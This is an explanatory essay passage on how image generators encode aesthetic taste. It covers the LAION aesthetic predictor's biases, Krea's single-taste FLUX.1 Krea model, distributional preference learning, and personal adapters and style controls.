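They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, mostly oil paintings and Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, western tastes.

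The museum results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because the predictor seems to give low scores to pictures of objects from any culture. Taylor and colleagues also raise this possibility. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached the threshold either, and only 1 of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects did. The WikiArt results are clearer evidence of a narrow taste because most of the comparisons are between paintings.

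In LAION's own collection, images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to get an aesthetic score of at least 6.5, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Taylor and colleagues connect this to a male gaze in western art. The captions can't show exactly what the predictor responded to, and Mannering and colleagues found no clear link between its scores and attractiveness.

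The original dataset of competition photographs recorded the full spread of votes, and its creators had noticed that photographs with unusually divided votes tended to be unconventional. This information could have made the predictor less narrow, but it was trained only on average scores. A photograph that half the voters rated 9 and half rated 1 would therefore count the same in training as one that everybody rated 5.

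### Training on one chosen taste

In 2025, Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator trained on the taste of its own team instead of a general standard. The team wanted to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright colours and blurred backgrounds. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), a blog post that quotes the team at length, explains their reasons. They accept that large pooled datasets help with anatomy, readable text and following a prompt, where a picture can be objectively wrong. But for beauty, they think it is "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together."

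Their example is one user who loves high fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A generator could learn either taste well, but they argue that combining the two satisfies neither person. In the earlier example, this generator would make C. Pooling can also produce A, which delights the majority and fails everyone else. Training on one taste avoids this problem only for people who share that taste.

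Some evidence suggests that the approach worked. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that the team got better results from fewer than a million carefully chosen images than from larger mixed datasets, and that public preference data often led to soft textures and bland compositions. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, from the company that makes the FLUX generators, people preferred the model's pictures to those of earlier open models. Both accounts rely on the developers' own tests, and the second measures success by pooled preferences, the standard the team had criticised.

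FLUX.1 Krea also followed Guo and colleagues' unusual prompts better than the three other FLUX generators they tested. But it started from a version with less tuning than the others, which may explain its flexibility better than its developers' taste does.

A chosen taste can be as narrow as a pooled one. Schuhmann's taste shaped the LAION predictor too, but other developers used its scores as a general measure of quality. Krea at least told users whose taste they were getting. It has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service, and the successor, Krea 2, is meant to cover many styles and let users choose among them.

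### The case for a common default

Someone who types "a harbour at dawn" leaves the weather, colours, viewpoint and much else to the generator. Without information about the user, a style that most people like is a sensible guess. It will often be a good one, because shared taste makes up a substantial part of people's ratings of ordinary photographs. In the example, a stranger shown A gets their favourite 60% of the time, compared with 40% for B. A popular default also means beginners don't have to learn how to describe lighting and composition.

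Guo and colleagues accept such a default if explicit requests can override it. They worry that an inflexible generator will gradually lead users to like what it makes, which they call "reversed alignment". This is possible, but they didn't test it, and experiments on repeated exposure suggest that people come to like some familiar pictures and tire of others. Helliwell's concern about art whose value people recognise only later also applies, because a generator that always returns to the default would rarely produce such art.

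### Keeping the spread, personal adapters and user control

One way to preserve disagreement is to have the reward model estimate a range of values for each option instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, every option gets an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance that someone picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

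Here Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. A large spread means people value the option very differently or judge it by different standards.

The researchers tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. When the researchers mixed the two sets without labels, the method detected that the annotators were not all applying one standard. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in value in the mixed set, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

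They then scored each answer by the low end of its range. With the better of two versions, 13% of harmful answers outscored safe ones, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

Avoiding answers that some people judge very badly makes sense when those answers are dangerous. With pictures, the same caution would favour C over anything that some people love and others hate. The spread would be more useful as a sign that the generator should offer several different pictures. It can't show which user would like which picture, and comparison data still can't distinguish people who value C at 6.5 from those who value it at 5.5, because both groups would make the same picks.

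Personal adapters could serve individual users. An adapter is a small set of added numbers that changes what a generator produces without retraining the whole model. Krea (2026) released a version of Krea 2 for people to train adapters on, so adapters are already in use. In the example, one adapter for people who like A and another for people who like B would give everyone a 10.

An adapter that reproduces the style of some chosen pictures may not have learned the user's taste. A program built to learn individuals' taste in paintings from about 140 ratings per person did poorly, partly because single ratings are noisy. An adapter trained on a few dozen picks would face the same problem. Groups of people with similar tastes could pool their data and share an adapter, but studies of art ratings have found a continuum of tastes more often than distinct groups.

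Explicit control needs less data because users say what they want. The best evidence that it can work comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that Nano Banana made unattractive pictures when asked and could still make attractive ones. They also describe AttriCtrl, which lets users adjust qualities such as brightness, detail and realism separately. It has only a few controls, and none is for deliberate ugliness.

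Steering a generator away from its default look also takes effort, and *The Rise of Opinionated Models* points out that only enthusiasts and professionals are likely to learn how. People may also ask for whatever is easiest to describe, like the students who explained their taste in posters and then chose ones they later liked less.

Krea 2 lets users supply a picture in the style they want, set how strongly it should influence the result, and mix several styles. A user who loves Monet's water lilies but can't explain why could supply one of the paintings. The generator must still infer which aspect of the picture the user wants. Lee and colleagues report that during development the subject of the reference picture often leaked into the result, so a user who wanted only Monet's brushwork might also have got the pond.
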